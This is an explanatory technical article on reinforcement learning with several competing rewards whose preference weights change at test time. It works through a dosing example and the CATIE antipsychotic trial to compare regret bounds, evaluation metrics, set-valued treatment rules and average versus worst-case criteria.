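# Training policies that still work when the weights on competing rewards change

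## Competing rewards, preference weights and what changes at test time

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions that earn as much reward as possible. Many tasks have several rewards that conflict. For example, a cancer treatment should shrink the tumour without causing side effects, but a stronger dose tends to shrink it more and make the patient feel worse. Designers usually give each reward a weight, add up the weighted rewards and train the program on the total. The trained program suits those weights but may perform badly under others.

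*Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from cancer treatment. The data for learning a treatment policy come from a hospital that puts a drug's efficacy ahead of avoiding side effects. Palliative care then needs a policy with the opposite priority, because it aims to keep the patient comfortable. The disease develops in the same way in both settings, but changing only the weights on the two rewards can turn a good treatment policy into a poor one.

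### Basic definitions

A state s describes the situation at one moment, for instance the size of the tumour and the patient's blood counts. An action a is something the decision-maker can do in that state, such as giving a certain dose. The dynamics P(s′ | s, a) give the probability of reaching each next state s′ after taking action a in state s. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

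With a single reward, a policy's discounted return is the total Σₜ γᵗ rₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, set out the standard version for several rewards. Its one departure from the single-reward case is that each step yields a vector reward r(s, a), with one entry for each thing that matters. The return vector collects the expected discounted total of every entry:

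J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Preference weights w are non-negative numbers, one per reward, that sum to one. The weighted return w·J(π) is the sum of the return vector's entries, each multiplied by its weight. Weighting the rewards at every step and then summing gives the same number, so for any fixed w the problem is an ordinary single-reward problem. The optimal value V\*(w) = max over π of w·J(π) is the highest weighted return that any available policy reaches at weights w. The regret of a policy π is how far its weighted return falls below this optimum, V\*(w) − w·J(π).

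One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of return vectors of policies that no other policy dominates. A convex coverage set contains, for every w, at least one policy that reaches V\*(w), and it is usually smaller than the Pareto front. Hayes and colleagues point out that a finite convex coverage set always exists when there are finitely many states and actions.

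Training weights are the weights used during learning, and test weights are those under which people later use and judge the learned policy. The test range is the set of test weights that may occur, and the test distribution gives the probability of each. Sharma and colleagues argue that a clinician can often name the limits of a reasonable range but not the probabilities within it, so they spread probability evenly over the range.

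### Three dosing policies

Suppose a clinic can choose among three policies, each with a return for efficacy and a return for freedom from side effects, measured on a common scale. With two rewards, a single number w determines both weights. Efficacy has weight w, and freedom from side effects has weight 1 − w.

| Policy | Efficacy | Freedom from side effects | Weighted return | At w = 0.9 | At w = 0.5 | At w = 0.2 |
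|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, aggressive | 10 | 0 | 10w | **9.0** | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| B, moderate | 7 | 6 | 6 + w | 6.9 | **6.5** | 6.2 |
| C, gentle | 2 | 9 | 9 − 7w | 2.7 | 5.5 | **7.6** |

Policy C is best when w is below 3/8, B when w is between 3/8 and 2/3, and A when w is above 2/3. A hospital that trains at w = 0.9 ends up with A. If palliative care uses A at w = 0.2, it gets a weighted return of 2.0. C would give 7.6, so the regret is 5.6.

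The example also shows why tuning weights by hand is awkward. Moving w from 0.4 to 0.6 does not change the best policy, but a small increase past 2/3 changes it to one that scores 10 instead of 7 on efficacy and 0 instead of 6 on freedom from side effects. Hayes and colleagues make the same point about power stations, where doubling the reward for power output need not double the output.

All three policies lie on the Pareto front, and a convex coverage set needs all three. A fourth policy D with return vector (8, 3) would also lie on the front, since A, B and C each do worse than D on one of the two rewards. But D is not the best choice at any w, because its weighted return, 3 + 5w, beats A only when w is below 0.6 and B only when w is above 0.75. Maximizing a weighted sum never selects a policy where the front bends inward, as it does at D, which matters for people whose trade-offs are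 not linear.

### A change of weights and other kinds of change

When the weights change, only the ranking of the policies changes, whereas a change in the dynamics alters the table of return vectors itself. If a new group of patients broke the drug down faster, A might give (6, 2) instead of (10, 0), and nobody could know this from the old figures. *BECON* (Bui and Huynh, 2026) distinguishes drift in the task, which changes what is desirable or allowed, from drift in the environment, which changes the process that generates the data. A program facing task drift need not relearn how the world responds to its actions. In *PROMO* (2026), for example, an operator alters the trade-off between a four-legged robot's objectives while it walks, which changes the scalar reward but not the transition dynamics.

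Algorithms that can adapt to new reward weights can still perform poorly in environments with new dynamics. In *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) trained eight multi-objective algorithms on randomly varied versions of six simulated tasks. They measured how much of the front of best achievable trade-offs each algorithm covered in a set of test environments, with 1 as a perfect score. The leading algorithm scored 0.66 on a simple lunar-landing task, 0.28 on a simulated running robot and 0.07 on Super Mario Bros.

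Both changes can happen together. A survey, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), lists shifts in reward or preference separately from shifts in dynamics but notes that deployed systems often face several at once. The cancer example is simpler than a real clinic, where palliative patients may be frailer than the patients in the original data and so respond differently to the same dose. New weights alone would not account for that difference.

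A mis-specified reward is a separate fault, in which an entry of r measures the wrong thing. If "efficacy" stands for tumour size on a scan while patients care about survival, no choice of w can correct the returns in the efficacy column. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) checked for this problem in language models. They took responses that several methods had already produced for a trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness, and rescored them with reward models that had not been used in training. Rewards-in-Context, which had done well under the original reward models, collapsed under the new ones. Lee and colleagues infer that it had fitted the original reward models rather than the qualities they were meant to measure.

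Learning rewards from human comparisons comes before weighting them. People pick the better of two outputs, and a reward model learns to predict their choices, which researchers also call "preferences". The model's score, such as a helpfulness score, is one entry of r. Preference weights then determine how much that entry counts relative to the others.

Learning a person's weights is a separate task, and low regret does not show that it has been done. In the dosing example, B has zero regret for every w between 3/8 and 2/3, so a patient for whom B is optimal could have any w in that interval. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) states more generally that a small regret bound over one set of feasible policies does not mean that the underlying weights are accurate, and that the bound generally does not transfer to another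 set of policies. If the clinic later added a policy between B and C, two patients who had both been satisfied with B might prefer different policies.

### What can be carried to new weights

A developer who expects the weights to change has several options. The developer can keep one fixed policy and accept its regret at the new weights. A stored set of policies lets the user switch to the best member, and a convex coverage set contains an optimal policy for every w; *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy* (2022) bases its transfer method on such a set. With a model of the dynamics, a planner can compute a fresh policy when new weights arrive, as Sharma and colleagues do in their cancer simulator. Experts trained on one reward each can be combined in proportion to the weights, by averaging their parameters or mixing their outputs. A conditioned policy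 receives w as an input and should behave like A, B or C depending on its value. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, chose a single network of this kind because the number of separately stored policies can grow considerably with the size of the problem. By Lee and colleagues' count for language models, serving N settings of the weights over M rewards requires N trained models with one policy per setting, M with combined experts, and one with a conditioned policy.

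### Scores and what they can hide

Expected utility is the average weighted return over the test distribution, but it is calculated in two different ways. Hayes and colleagues define it for a set of policies and assume that the user picks the best member at each w. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the return of the policy that runs when the input is w. The two results can differ greatly for a conditioned policy. For example, a faulty policy might reverse the weights, so that at w it behaves as it should at 1 − w. With w spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best-member calculation gives 7.56, the same as for a flawless policy, because A, B and C all appear among its behaviours. The return that users would get averages only 3.69, compared with 6.5 if the policy always prescribed B.

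Either version needs a test distribution, and an average can hide poor results for some people. If nine patients in ten have w = 0.9 and the tenth has w = 0.2, always using A scores 8.3 on average but only 2.0 for the tenth patient.

Hypervolume can be computed without a distribution of weights. It is the area (or volume, with more than two rewards) of the region that a set of return vectors dominates, measured from a reference point chosen to be worse than the results of interest. With the reference point at (0, 0), policies A, B and C cover an area of 48. A contributes nothing to this area, although it is the best policy for a third of all weights. Adding D, which is not the best policy for any weights, raises the area to 51. Moving the reference point to (0, −10) raises A's contribution to 30. Hayes and colleagues advise against hypervolume when trade-offs are linear, partly because of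 this mismatch between hypervolume and how useful a policy is. In their example from a simulated dam, one step of training almost doubled the policies' expected utility but raised the hypervolume by only 30%.

Hypervolume also does not depend on which weights produced which behaviour, so the policy that reads its weights backwards still scores the full 48. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for conditioned policies, notes the related weakness that an agent that only sometimes comes close to the ideal front can still have a high hypervolume, even though a user who makes a single request cannot rely on the result.

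The worst weighted return is the lowest value of w·J over the test weights, where J is the return vector of whichever policy runs at w. Lee and colleagues report it together with the gap between the highest and lowest weighted returns. A policy can have a small gap because it ignores the weights. Always prescribing B gives weighted returns between 6 and 7, a gap of 1, while switching perfectly among A, B and C gives returns between 6.375 and 10, a gap of 3.625. Always prescribing B therefore looks fairer, even though it is worse at nearly every w outside the middle range. Its worst weighted return, 6, is only slightly lower than the 6.375 of perfect switching, so that score barely distinguishes the two. The largest regret shows the problem more clearly, because always prescribing B has a regret of 3 at both w = 0 and w = 1.

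Lee and colleagues' own measurements support the warning. On the harmlessness–helpfulness trade-off, Panacea, a conditioned model, had a gap of 1.245, while Bone Soups, which merges experts, had a gap of 2.003. But Bone Soups gave the higher return, both at the weights where it did worst (0.407 against 0.315) and on average (1.124 against 0.766).

de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, tested directly whether common scores can pick out a policy that responds to its weights. In three games they compared a conditioned agent with two agents that never receive the weights. An unresponsive agent had the highest hypervolume and the highest expected utility in two of the three. In the multiplayer battle game its expected utility was 2.307, against 1.690 for the conditioned agent. Sparsity, which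 measures the spacing between neighbouring return vectors and counts lower as better, favoured the unresponsive agents in all three games. *LEMUR* (2026) gives the reason: a front that has collapsed to a single solution has no wide gaps in it.

To address this, de las Heras Molins and colleagues propose measuring the rank correlation between each reward's weight and its return. In Tetris the conditioned agent scored between 0.70 and 0.87 on all three rewards. In Snake it scored 0.96 on one reward and −0.66 on another, so raising the second weight tended to lower the return it was meant to raise. This measure is incomplete too, because it shows whether returns follow the weights but not how high they are. A policy whose returns all fell five points below those of A, B and C would have the same rank correlations as the original. In the battle game, the unresponsive agent earned more than the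 one that followed the weights, so a user would have been better off with it on average.

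## What a fixed policy loses when the weights change

A fixed policy behaves the same way when the weights change, so its return vector J(π) is constant and its weighted return w·J(π) is a linear function of w. In the dosing example, the weighted returns of A, B and C are the lines 10w, 6 + w and 9 − 7w. The slope of each line is the policy's efficacy return minus its return for freedom from side effects.

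### The optimal value as a maximum of straight lines

The optimal value V\*(w) is the height of the highest line at w. The best policy changes from C to B at w = 3/8 and from B to A at w = 2/3. These weights are called breakpoints.

The slopes of the successive lines rise from −7 to 1 to 10, so V\* is convex, meaning that between any two of its points it never lies above the straight line joining them. For example, V\* is 7.6 at w = 0.2 and 9.0 at w = 0.9. The average of these is 8.3, but V\* is only 6.55 at the midpoint, w = 0.55. A patient at the midpoint cares about both rewards and has to compromise in a way that patients at the other two weights do not. The rising slopes also mean that the best policy's efficacy never falls as w increases, and here it goes from 2 to 7 to 10.

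The line of a fixed policy touches V\* where that policy is best and lies below it everywhere else. The gap is the regret. For A, the regret is zero above w = 2/3, 6 − 9w between the breakpoints, and 9 − 17w below 3/8. A clinic that learned A at w = 0.95 can use it at 0.7 without losing anything. The best policy changes abruptly at a breakpoint, but the regret from keeping the old one starts at zero. At w = 0.65, just past the breakpoint, B is better, but A's regret is only 0.15. It grows to 0.6 at w = 0.6 and 1.5 at w = 0.5.

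### A bound on the loss

A developer can limit the regret without drawing the whole curve. Let w₀ be the training weights and w the test weights, both written as vectors. Let π₀ be optimal at w₀ and π_w optimal at w, and write D = J(π_w) − J(π₀) for the difference between their return vectors. The regret of π₀ at the test weights is

w·J(π_w) − w·J(π₀) = w·D = w₀·D + (w − w₀)·D

The term w₀·D cannot be positive, because no policy has a higher weighted return than π₀ at w₀. Dropping it gives

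regret ≤ (w − w₀)·D ≤ ‖w − w₀‖₁ × maxᵢ |Dᵢ|

Here ‖w − w₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes in the weights (the L1 distance), and maxᵢ |Dᵢ| is the largest absolute difference in any single return.

Policy A was learned at w = 0.7 and is used at w = 0.5, where B is the best policy. The weight vector moves from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.5), a change of (−0.2, 0.2). D is (7, 6) − (10, 0) = (−3, 6), so the first bound is 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8. The actual regret is 6.5 − 5.0 = 1.5. The bound is 0.3 higher because it drops the amount by which B falls short of A at the training weights. The second bound is looser, at 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, but can be computed with less information. If every return lies between 0 and 10, no entry of D can exceed 10, so the regret is at most 0.4 × 10 = 4 whatever the new best policy is.

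Most learned policies are only approximately optimal. If π₀ falls short of the optimum by ε at w₀, then w₀·D can be as large as ε, and both bounds rise by ε.

The bound can also greatly overstate the loss. Had the clinic learned A at w = 0.95, the first bound at 0.5 would be 4.05, although the policy and its regret of 1.5 would be unchanged. The bound is loose because most of the shift from 0.95 to 0.5 lies in the segment where A is optimal and has no regret. Since the derivation only requires π₀ to be optimal at w₀, a developer who knows the breakpoint can use its value, 2/3, in place of the training weight. The bound then equals the regret, (2/3 − 1/2) × 9 = 1.5.

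### Finding the best action for every weight

Locating the breakpoints is harder when treatment takes several steps, because each early choice affects the later ones. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy solved this problem for clinical trial data in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (2012). Their method computes the best action for all weights at once by working backwards from the last treatment decision:

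1. At the last decision, each treatment's expected weighted reward is a straight line in w. The highest lines form the value function for that patient state, and the method stores only its breakpoints and the values there.
2. One decision earlier, a treatment may lead to several states. The method averages their value functions according to the probability of reaching each state. The average is again made of straight pieces, and its breakpoints are those of all the functions that went into it.
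3. The method adds the immediate reward, which is linear and creates no new breakpoints.
4. Within each interval between breakpoints, it again compares the treatments and keeps the highest line, which may add further breakpoints. It repeats these steps until it reaches the first decision.

Suppose a first treatment leads with equal probability to one of two states. In one, the clinic can choose among A, B and C. In the other, it can choose between two policies with return vectors (6, 0) and (0, 6), whose lines cross at w = 1/2. The average of the best values in the two states has breakpoints at 3/8, 1/2 and 2/3. Its values at 0, 3/8, 1/2, 2/3 and 1 are 7.5, 5.06, 4.75, 5.33 and 8, which determine it completely because it is linear between breakpoints.

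The weights at which a complete policy is best always form a single unbroken range, but the weights at which a first treatment is best may not. If one drug can be followed by either A or C and another commits the patient to B, the first drug is best when the weight is below 3/8 or above 2/3. Someone who checked only the two ends of the range might wrongly conclude that the first drug is best everywhere.

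Patients in trial data differ in continuous measurements such as symptom scores, and few share exactly the same state, so Lizotte and colleagues estimate the values with linear regression. A regression estimate adds up the patients' values after multiplying each by a number that can be negative. A negative multiple of a convex function is concave, so the estimated value of a treatment may not be convex even though the true value is. Earlier algorithms that relied on convexity cannot represent such estimates, but storing breakpoints and values works for any function made of straight pieces.

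Each earlier decision can in principle multiply the number of breakpoints by the number of patients times the number of treatments. *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, by Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, reports far fewer in tests on data of realistic size. With 1,290 patients, three treatments and three decisions, there were about 3,000 breakpoints, compared with a worst case of 15 million. The calculation took 6.55 seconds.

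With three rewards, the possible weights fill a triangle instead of a line, and the value function is linear on each of the polygons that divide it. Averaging over next states means overlaying many such divisions. Intersecting every polygon with every other would be impractical, so Lizotte and colleagues use a standard method, constrained Delaunay triangulation, to cut the overlaid figure into small triangles on which every function is linear. The worst-case number of pieces then grows at the same rate as with two rewards. They left the case of more than three rewards open.

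### Schizophrenia drugs in the CATIE trial

Lizotte and colleagues applied the method to CATIE, an 18-month American trial of antipsychotic drugs. In Phase 1 the investigators gave most patients one of five drugs at random: olanzapine, risperidone, quetiapine, ziprasidone or perphenazine. Patients could stop taking their drug at a monthly visit and move to Phase 2. Those whose first drug had not controlled their symptoms had an even chance of getting clozapine, a more toxic drug that doctors keep as a last resort, and otherwise got olanzapine, risperidone or quetiapine. Those who stopped because of side effects got one of the original drugs other than perphenazine.

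The first analysis used two rewards, symptoms and body mass index. Weight gain is a serious side effect of many antipsychotics. Each reward is 100 minus the patient's percentile at the end of the study, measured against all patients at the start, so higher is better for both. The table gives the best drug for a patient with median symptoms as the weights shift from symptoms to body mass index.

| Group | Symptoms only | In between | Body mass only | Not best for any patient at any weights |
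|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Olanzapine | Olanzapine, then ziprasidone | Ziprasidone | Perphenazine, quetiapine |
| Phase 2, after side effects | Olanzapine | Risperidone | Ziprasidone | Quetiapine |
| Phase 2, after lack of effect | Clozapine | Clozapine over most of the range | One of the other three drugs | None |

The ranges also depend on the patient's state. Among patients who had stopped an earlier drug because of side effects, risperidone was the best choice for those with mild symptoms even when only symptoms counted.

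For patients whose first drug had not worked, a fixed policy of prescribing clozapine would lose nothing over most of the range of reward weights, and would be worse only for those who care strongly about their body weight. For patients whose first drug had caused side effects, the range splits into three segments with different best drugs, so a fixed choice is more likely to be wrong for someone.

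Adding quality of life as a third reward changed little in Phase 2. Once the weight on body mass was fixed, the best drug after side effects usually did not depend on how the remaining weight was split between symptoms and quality of life. Lizotte and colleagues suggest that a drug that relieves symptoms also improves quality of life. This matters for the bound because a large change in the weights can be harmless when it only shifts weight between rewards that rank the treatments alike. The third reward had more effect in Phase 1. Ziprasidone's region grew as weight moved from symptoms to quality of life, and every drug was now best for someone.

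They call the approach inverse preference elicitation. A doctor can show for which weights each treatment is best without first estimating the patient's weights. These ranges of weights can be stated as exchange rates that a patient can judge. In the dosing example, A suits someone who would give up at least two points of freedom from side effects for one point of efficacy. C suits someone who would give up less than 0.6 of a point, and B suits everyone in between. A patient near one of these limits can decide on other grounds, such as cost or how often to take the drug.

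The position of a breakpoint is meaningful only relative to the units of the rewards. If the clinic recorded freedom from side effects on a scale ten times as fine, the return vectors would become (10, 0), (7, 60) and (2, 90), and the breakpoints would move from 0.375 and 0.667 to 0.857 and 0.952. A would then be best for less than 5% of the range instead of a third, although no drug had changed. Lizotte and colleagues multiplied the body-mass reward by 50 and found that the ranges for olanzapine and risperidone shrank to very narrow intervals at one end, but the order of the drugs stayed the same. Their exact method still finds such intervals. Solving for a few chosen weights takes less computation but could miss risperidone altogether.

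Their analysis gives no margins of error for the breakpoints and does not correct for bias from missing data. The lack of error margins is somewhat less worrying because a small error moves a breakpoint far only when the two policies' value lines have similar slopes, and choosing the wrong policy near the breakpoint then loses little value. An error in a policy's estimated value moves a breakpoint by the error divided by the difference in slopes. If the clinic overestimated B by 0.5 at every w, the breakpoint between B and A would appear at 0.722 instead of 0.667.

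### One composite outcome for patients who differ

Solving for every weight is still unusual. Wang and Tom (2026) say in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* that much of the field looks for the one treatment rule that would give the best average outcome if everyone followed it. When there are several outcomes, researchers must first combine them into one composite, which fixes the weights for all future patients. According to *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes* (2024), it is nearly impossible to foresee how the choice of composite will affect the resulting strategy.

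*Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson, 2014) simulates applying such a rule to patients with other preferences. Each simulated patient had two characteristics that determined how two treatments would affect two outcomes. For each outcome, the researchers set a clinically meaningful difference, the smallest one that would justify switching treatments. The outcomes conflicted, meaning that each treatment was meaningfully better on one of them, for 10% of patients in the first setting, 45% in the second and 80% in the third. In every setting, another 10% had no meaningful difference on either outcome, and the rest had one clearly better treatment.

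One composite rule gave the first outcome a weight of 0.5 and another gave it 0.25. Laber and colleagues calculated each rule's average regret for patients whose true weight lay between 0 and 1. When the outcomes rarely conflicted, both rules did well unless the assumed weight was grossly wrong. In the other two settings, even a slightly wrong weight could bring a rule's regret close to that of a doctor who picked the worse treatment whenever the outcomes conflicted.

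This result is consistent with the bound, which allows only a small loss after a small shift, because even the worst choice loses little just beyond a breakpoint. The parameters of the third setting show this. For a patient with average characteristics, one treatment scores −1 on the first outcome and 1.6 on the second, and the other scores 1 and −1.6. They tie when the first outcome has a weight of about 0.62. The composite rule with equal weights chooses the first treatment, which is wrong for a patient whose true weight is 0.7. The treatments are still nearly tied at that weight, so the regret is only 0.44, the largest possible there. At a weight of 1, the same choice has a regret of 2.

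### Returning a set of treatments

As an alternative, Laber and colleagues propose a set-valued rule. It recommends a single treatment if that treatment is meaningfully better on one outcome and not meaningfully worse on the other. Otherwise it returns both treatments and leaves the choice to the doctor and patient. Using the rule requires specifying how large a difference is meaningful for each outcome, but not how to trade one outcome off against the other.

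The regret of such a rule depends on who makes the final choice. Laber and colleagues considered a doctor who picks the better of the returned treatments 75% of the time, and an adversary who always picks the worse one. With the doctor, regret stayed fairly stable across all three settings and all preferences. In the first setting, even the adversary, limited to the returned set, did better than the doctor choosing freely between both treatments, because the rule had already removed so many bad options. That advantage faded as conflicts became more common.

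However, the comparison with the composite rules is uneven. In the third setting, the set-valued rule returns both treatments for about nine patients in ten, so nearly all of its performance there comes from the assumption that doctors choose correctly three times out of four. The composite rules are evaluated without this assumption, so a fairer test would let the same doctor overrule a composite recommendation that did not suit the patient.

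Laber and colleagues' method can leave out useful advice about how the best treatment depends on the weights, as it did on the CATIE data. They treated a difference of five percentile points as meaningful. For the 295 patients who had stopped their first drug because of side effects, the options were olanzapine and any of the other three drugs, and the rule returned both options for every patient. Their regressions estimated that, for a patient at the median, olanzapine was about 6.5 points better on symptoms and 8 points worse on body mass. These estimates imply that olanzapine is better for a patient who gives symptoms more than about 0.55 of the weight. The set of two treatments omits this threshold, although a doctor could work it out from the estimated outcomes behind the set.

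The rule recommended a single option more often when one difference was much larger than the other. Among the 56 patients whose earlier drug had failed to control symptoms, clozapine was about 19 points better on symptoms for the median patient and only 2 points worse on body mass. The rule recommended clozapine alone for most of them. It returned both options for roughly the leanest quarter, for whom clozapine was expected to be more than five points worse on body mass.

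Setting meaningful differences also requires some of the judgement that the method is meant to avoid. If doctors required a seven-point difference on symptoms instead of five, olanzapine's 6.5-point advantage would no longer count, but its 8-point disadvantage still would. The rule would then steer the median patient away from olanzapine, even if that patient cared only about symptoms and so had a higher expected return on olanzapine.

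### Several stages and changing preferences

The recursion over all reward weights assumes that a patient keeps the same weights throughout treatment. But someone who has gained a lot of body weight on one drug may care more about avoiding further gain when choosing the next. Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, therefore drop this assumption and also allow nonlinear trade-offs. They extend set-valued rules from two treatments and at most two decisions to any number of each.

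Their basic version keeps every treatment that no other treatment dominates. They give an example with four treatments, whose expected rewards are (1, 9), (9, 1), (4.9, 4.9) and (4.6, 4.6). Like policy D in the dosing example, the third is not the best at any linear weights, but a patient who wants to avoid a very bad result on either reward might well choose it. The fourth is slightly worse than the third on both rewards, so the basic version drops it, but Lizotte and Laber argue that a doctor may still want to see it, for instance if the patient is allergic to the third.

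For that reason they also tried ignoring small differences, but then a treatment that isn't worth recommending can eliminate one that is. Suppose three treatments have rewards (4.9, 4.9), (3, 5.2) and (1.8, 5.6), and advantages of up to 0.5 are ignored. The first treatment eliminates the second, and the second eliminates the third, but the first does not eliminate the third, whose advantage of 0.7 on the second reward is too large to ignore. The third treatment would therefore stay on the list if the second were not there. Lizotte and Laber avoid this by letting one treatment eliminate another only if it is at least as good on every reward and meaningfully better on one. They use the looser comparison only to attach a warning to a treatment.

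Early decisions are harder to evaluate because the value of a first drug depends on what the patient will choose later. The method therefore has to consider many possible later policies, more than 10¹²⁴ for CATIE patients who had stopped because of side effects. Lizotte and Laber kept only the policies that a linear scoring of the patient's measurements could produce, which left 1,213. They could then keep a first drug if it was undominated under at least one of these policies or, more cautiously, only if it was undominated under all of them.

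They counted how many of the five Phase 1 drugs each version would offer:

| Condition for keeping a drug | Average number kept | Patient states in which at least one drug drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Best for some fixed linear weights | 2.26 | 100% |
| Undominated under at least one later policy | 4.14 | 68% |
| As above, ignoring small differences and removing drugs with a warning | 4.30 | 55% |
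| Undominated under every later policy, ignoring small differences | 2.56 | 100% |

When two versions are equally acceptable, Lizotte and Laber prefer the one that offers more choice. But a method that always returned all five drugs would score 5.00 without helping anyone, and they did not test whether patients would do better with longer lists. A patient who can state linear weights can usually narrow the shortest list to one drug, so that list is more informative than its length suggests. For a patient whose preferences may change, the cautious version's list is only slightly longer, at 2.56 drugs on average, and each drug remains a defensible first choice as long as later choices also come from the recommended sets.

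## Average, worst-case and regret criteria over a range of test weights

A clinic that has to choose a policy before it knows a patient's weights needs a way to judge each policy over the whole test range. Researchers use three criteria:

- The average criterion selects the policy with the highest average weighted return, E[w·J(π)], under the test distribution.
- The worst-case-return criterion, or maximin, selects the policy whose lowest weighted return over the test range is highest.
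- The worst-case-regret criterion, or minimax regret, selects the policy whose largest regret over the test range, max [V\*(w) − w·J(π)], is lowest.

The average requires a probability for every choice of weights. The two worst-case criteria require the limits of the range instead, and regret also requires calculating or estimating V\*(w), the reward that a policy specialized for the weights w would earn.

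The table applies the criteria to the dosing example, with w spread evenly from 0 to 1 for the average.

| Policy | Average return | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 5.0 | 0 | 9 |
| Always B | 6.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Always C | 5.5 | 2 | 8 |
| B with probability 7/8, C with probability 1/8 | 6.375 | 6.375 | 3.625 |
| Perfect switching among A, B and C | 7.56 | 6.375 | 0 |

B is the best of the three original policies on every criterion, but the clinic can raise the lowest return by choosing randomly between B and C. With the probabilities in the table, the expected return vector is (6.375, 6.375), so the expected weighted return is 6.375 at every w. No fixed policy can guarantee more, because V\* is 6.375 at w = 3/8. This guarantee holds only on average over the random choice. A patient at w = 1 has a one in eight chance of getting C and a return of 2.

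The lottery has a larger worst-case regret than B, and no other mixture can improve on B's worst-case regret of 3. A mixture with a regret below 3 at every weight would have to score more than 7 on efficacy and more than 6 on freedom from side effects. It would then beat B at w = 0.5, which is impossible because B is optimal there.

The limits of the range can matter more than the choice of criterion. A is optimal at every weight from 0.7 to 1, so all three criteria select it over that range. If the clinic reduces the lower limit to 0.6, A still has the higher average return (8.0 against 6.8 for B) and the smaller worst-case regret (0.6 against 3), but maximin selects B because A's lowest return is 6.0 and B's is 6.6. Compared with A, B gives patients a return 0.6 higher at a weight of 0.6 and 3 lower at a weight of 1.

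### Why a fixed policy trains at the mean weight

A policy that cannot see w has the same return vector whatever w is, so J(π) comes out of the average:

E[w·J(π)] = E[w]·J(π)

The right-hand side is the weighted return at the mean weights. So the policy with the best average return over a test distribution is the one that is optimal at the mean weights, and nothing else about the distribution affects the choice. If w is spread evenly from 0 to 1, always using A, B or C gives an average of 5, 6.5 or 5.5 respectively. The averages are the same if every patient has w = 0.5, or if half have w = 0 and half have w = 1. Average regret ranks fixed policies in the same order, because each policy's average regret is E[V\*(w)], which is the same for every policy, minus its average return.

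A developer who varies the weights during training without showing them to the policy is therefore training for the mean weights. Varying the weights helps only if something adapts to w, such as a conditioned policy, a planner that computes a new policy or a user who picks from a set of policies. Adaptation can add at most E[V\*(w)] − V\*(E[w]) to the average, which is never negative because V\* is convex. In the dosing example, this maximum is 0 if every patient has w = 0.5, 1.06 if w is evenly spread and 3 if the patients are split between the two ends.

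A policy can also adapt partly or wrongly. Let J(w) be the return vector of whatever policy runs at w. Its average weighted return splits into two parts:

E[w·J(w)] = E[w]·E[J(w)] + Σᵢ Cov(wᵢ, Jᵢ(w))

The covariance is positive when a reward's return tends to be higher where its weight is higher. With w evenly spread, perfect switching has an average return vector of (6.125, 5.125), which scores 5.625 at the mean weights. Patients would get this average if the clinic handed out the same prescriptions at random, and it is less than B's 6.5. Matching prescriptions to patients adds 1.94 and brings the average to 7.56. The faulty policy that reads its weights backwards has the same average return vector but a covariance of −1.94, so it averages 3.69.

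Lee and colleagues use the same split to analyse language models. Developers usually penalize a language model during training for drifting from its starting point. A model that ignores w ends up the same as one trained on the mean-weighted reward. With M rewards and a symmetric distribution of weights, each reward has a mean weight of 1/M, so the penalty is M times as strong relative to that reward as it would be for an expert trained on it alone. Dividing the penalty by M corrects this exactly for a model that ignores w, but only roughly for one that partly responds to it.

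### How an average can ignore rare weights

Lee and colleagues use two policies to argue against relying on an average. Suppose a fraction ε of the test distribution falls in a rare region of weights. A robust policy has a return of u outside the region and v inside it, with v no higher than u. A second policy's return is Δ higher outside the region and Δ lower inside it. Its average is higher by (1 − 2ε)Δ, which is positive whenever ε is less than one half, but its lowest return is lower by Δ. With u = 7, v = 6, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the second policy averages 8.5 against the robust policy's 6.9, but its lowest return is 4 instead of 6.

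The rival can lose more in the rare region than it gains elsewhere and still have the higher average, as long as its loss is less than (1 − ε)/ε times its gain. This limit is 9 times the gain if the region holds 10% of the probability, and 99 times if it holds 1%.

In the dosing example, suppose most patients have w = 0.9 and the rest have w = 0.2. Switching everyone from B to A raises the reward by 2.1 for each patient in the majority and lowers it by 4.2 for each patient in the minority. A has the higher average reward as long as the minority is less than a third of patients. At exactly a third, the mean weight is 2/3 and the two policies have the same average.

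A policy that takes the weights as input can avoid this sacrifice by giving A to the majority and C to the minority. More generally, Lee and colleagues prove that if such a conditioned policy comes within some margin of V\*(w) at every w, its average return under any test distribution is within that margin of the best possible, and so is its worst-case average over any set of distributions. This holds because no policy can exceed V\* at any w. The choice of criterion therefore matters only to the extent that a policy falls short of V\*, for instance because the network is too small or has trained too briefly.

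The converse is false. A policy can have the best possible worst-case return and still be far from optimal at some weights.

### Low return and high regret

Suppose a conditioned policy is optimal at every w except w = 1, where it prescribes B. A patient who cares only about efficacy gets 7 instead of 10, a regret of 3. But the policy's lowest return is 6.375, at w = 0.375, where its regret is zero. A procedure that concentrates on the weights with the lowest return would keep training the policy at w = 0.375 and would not correct the error at w = 1.

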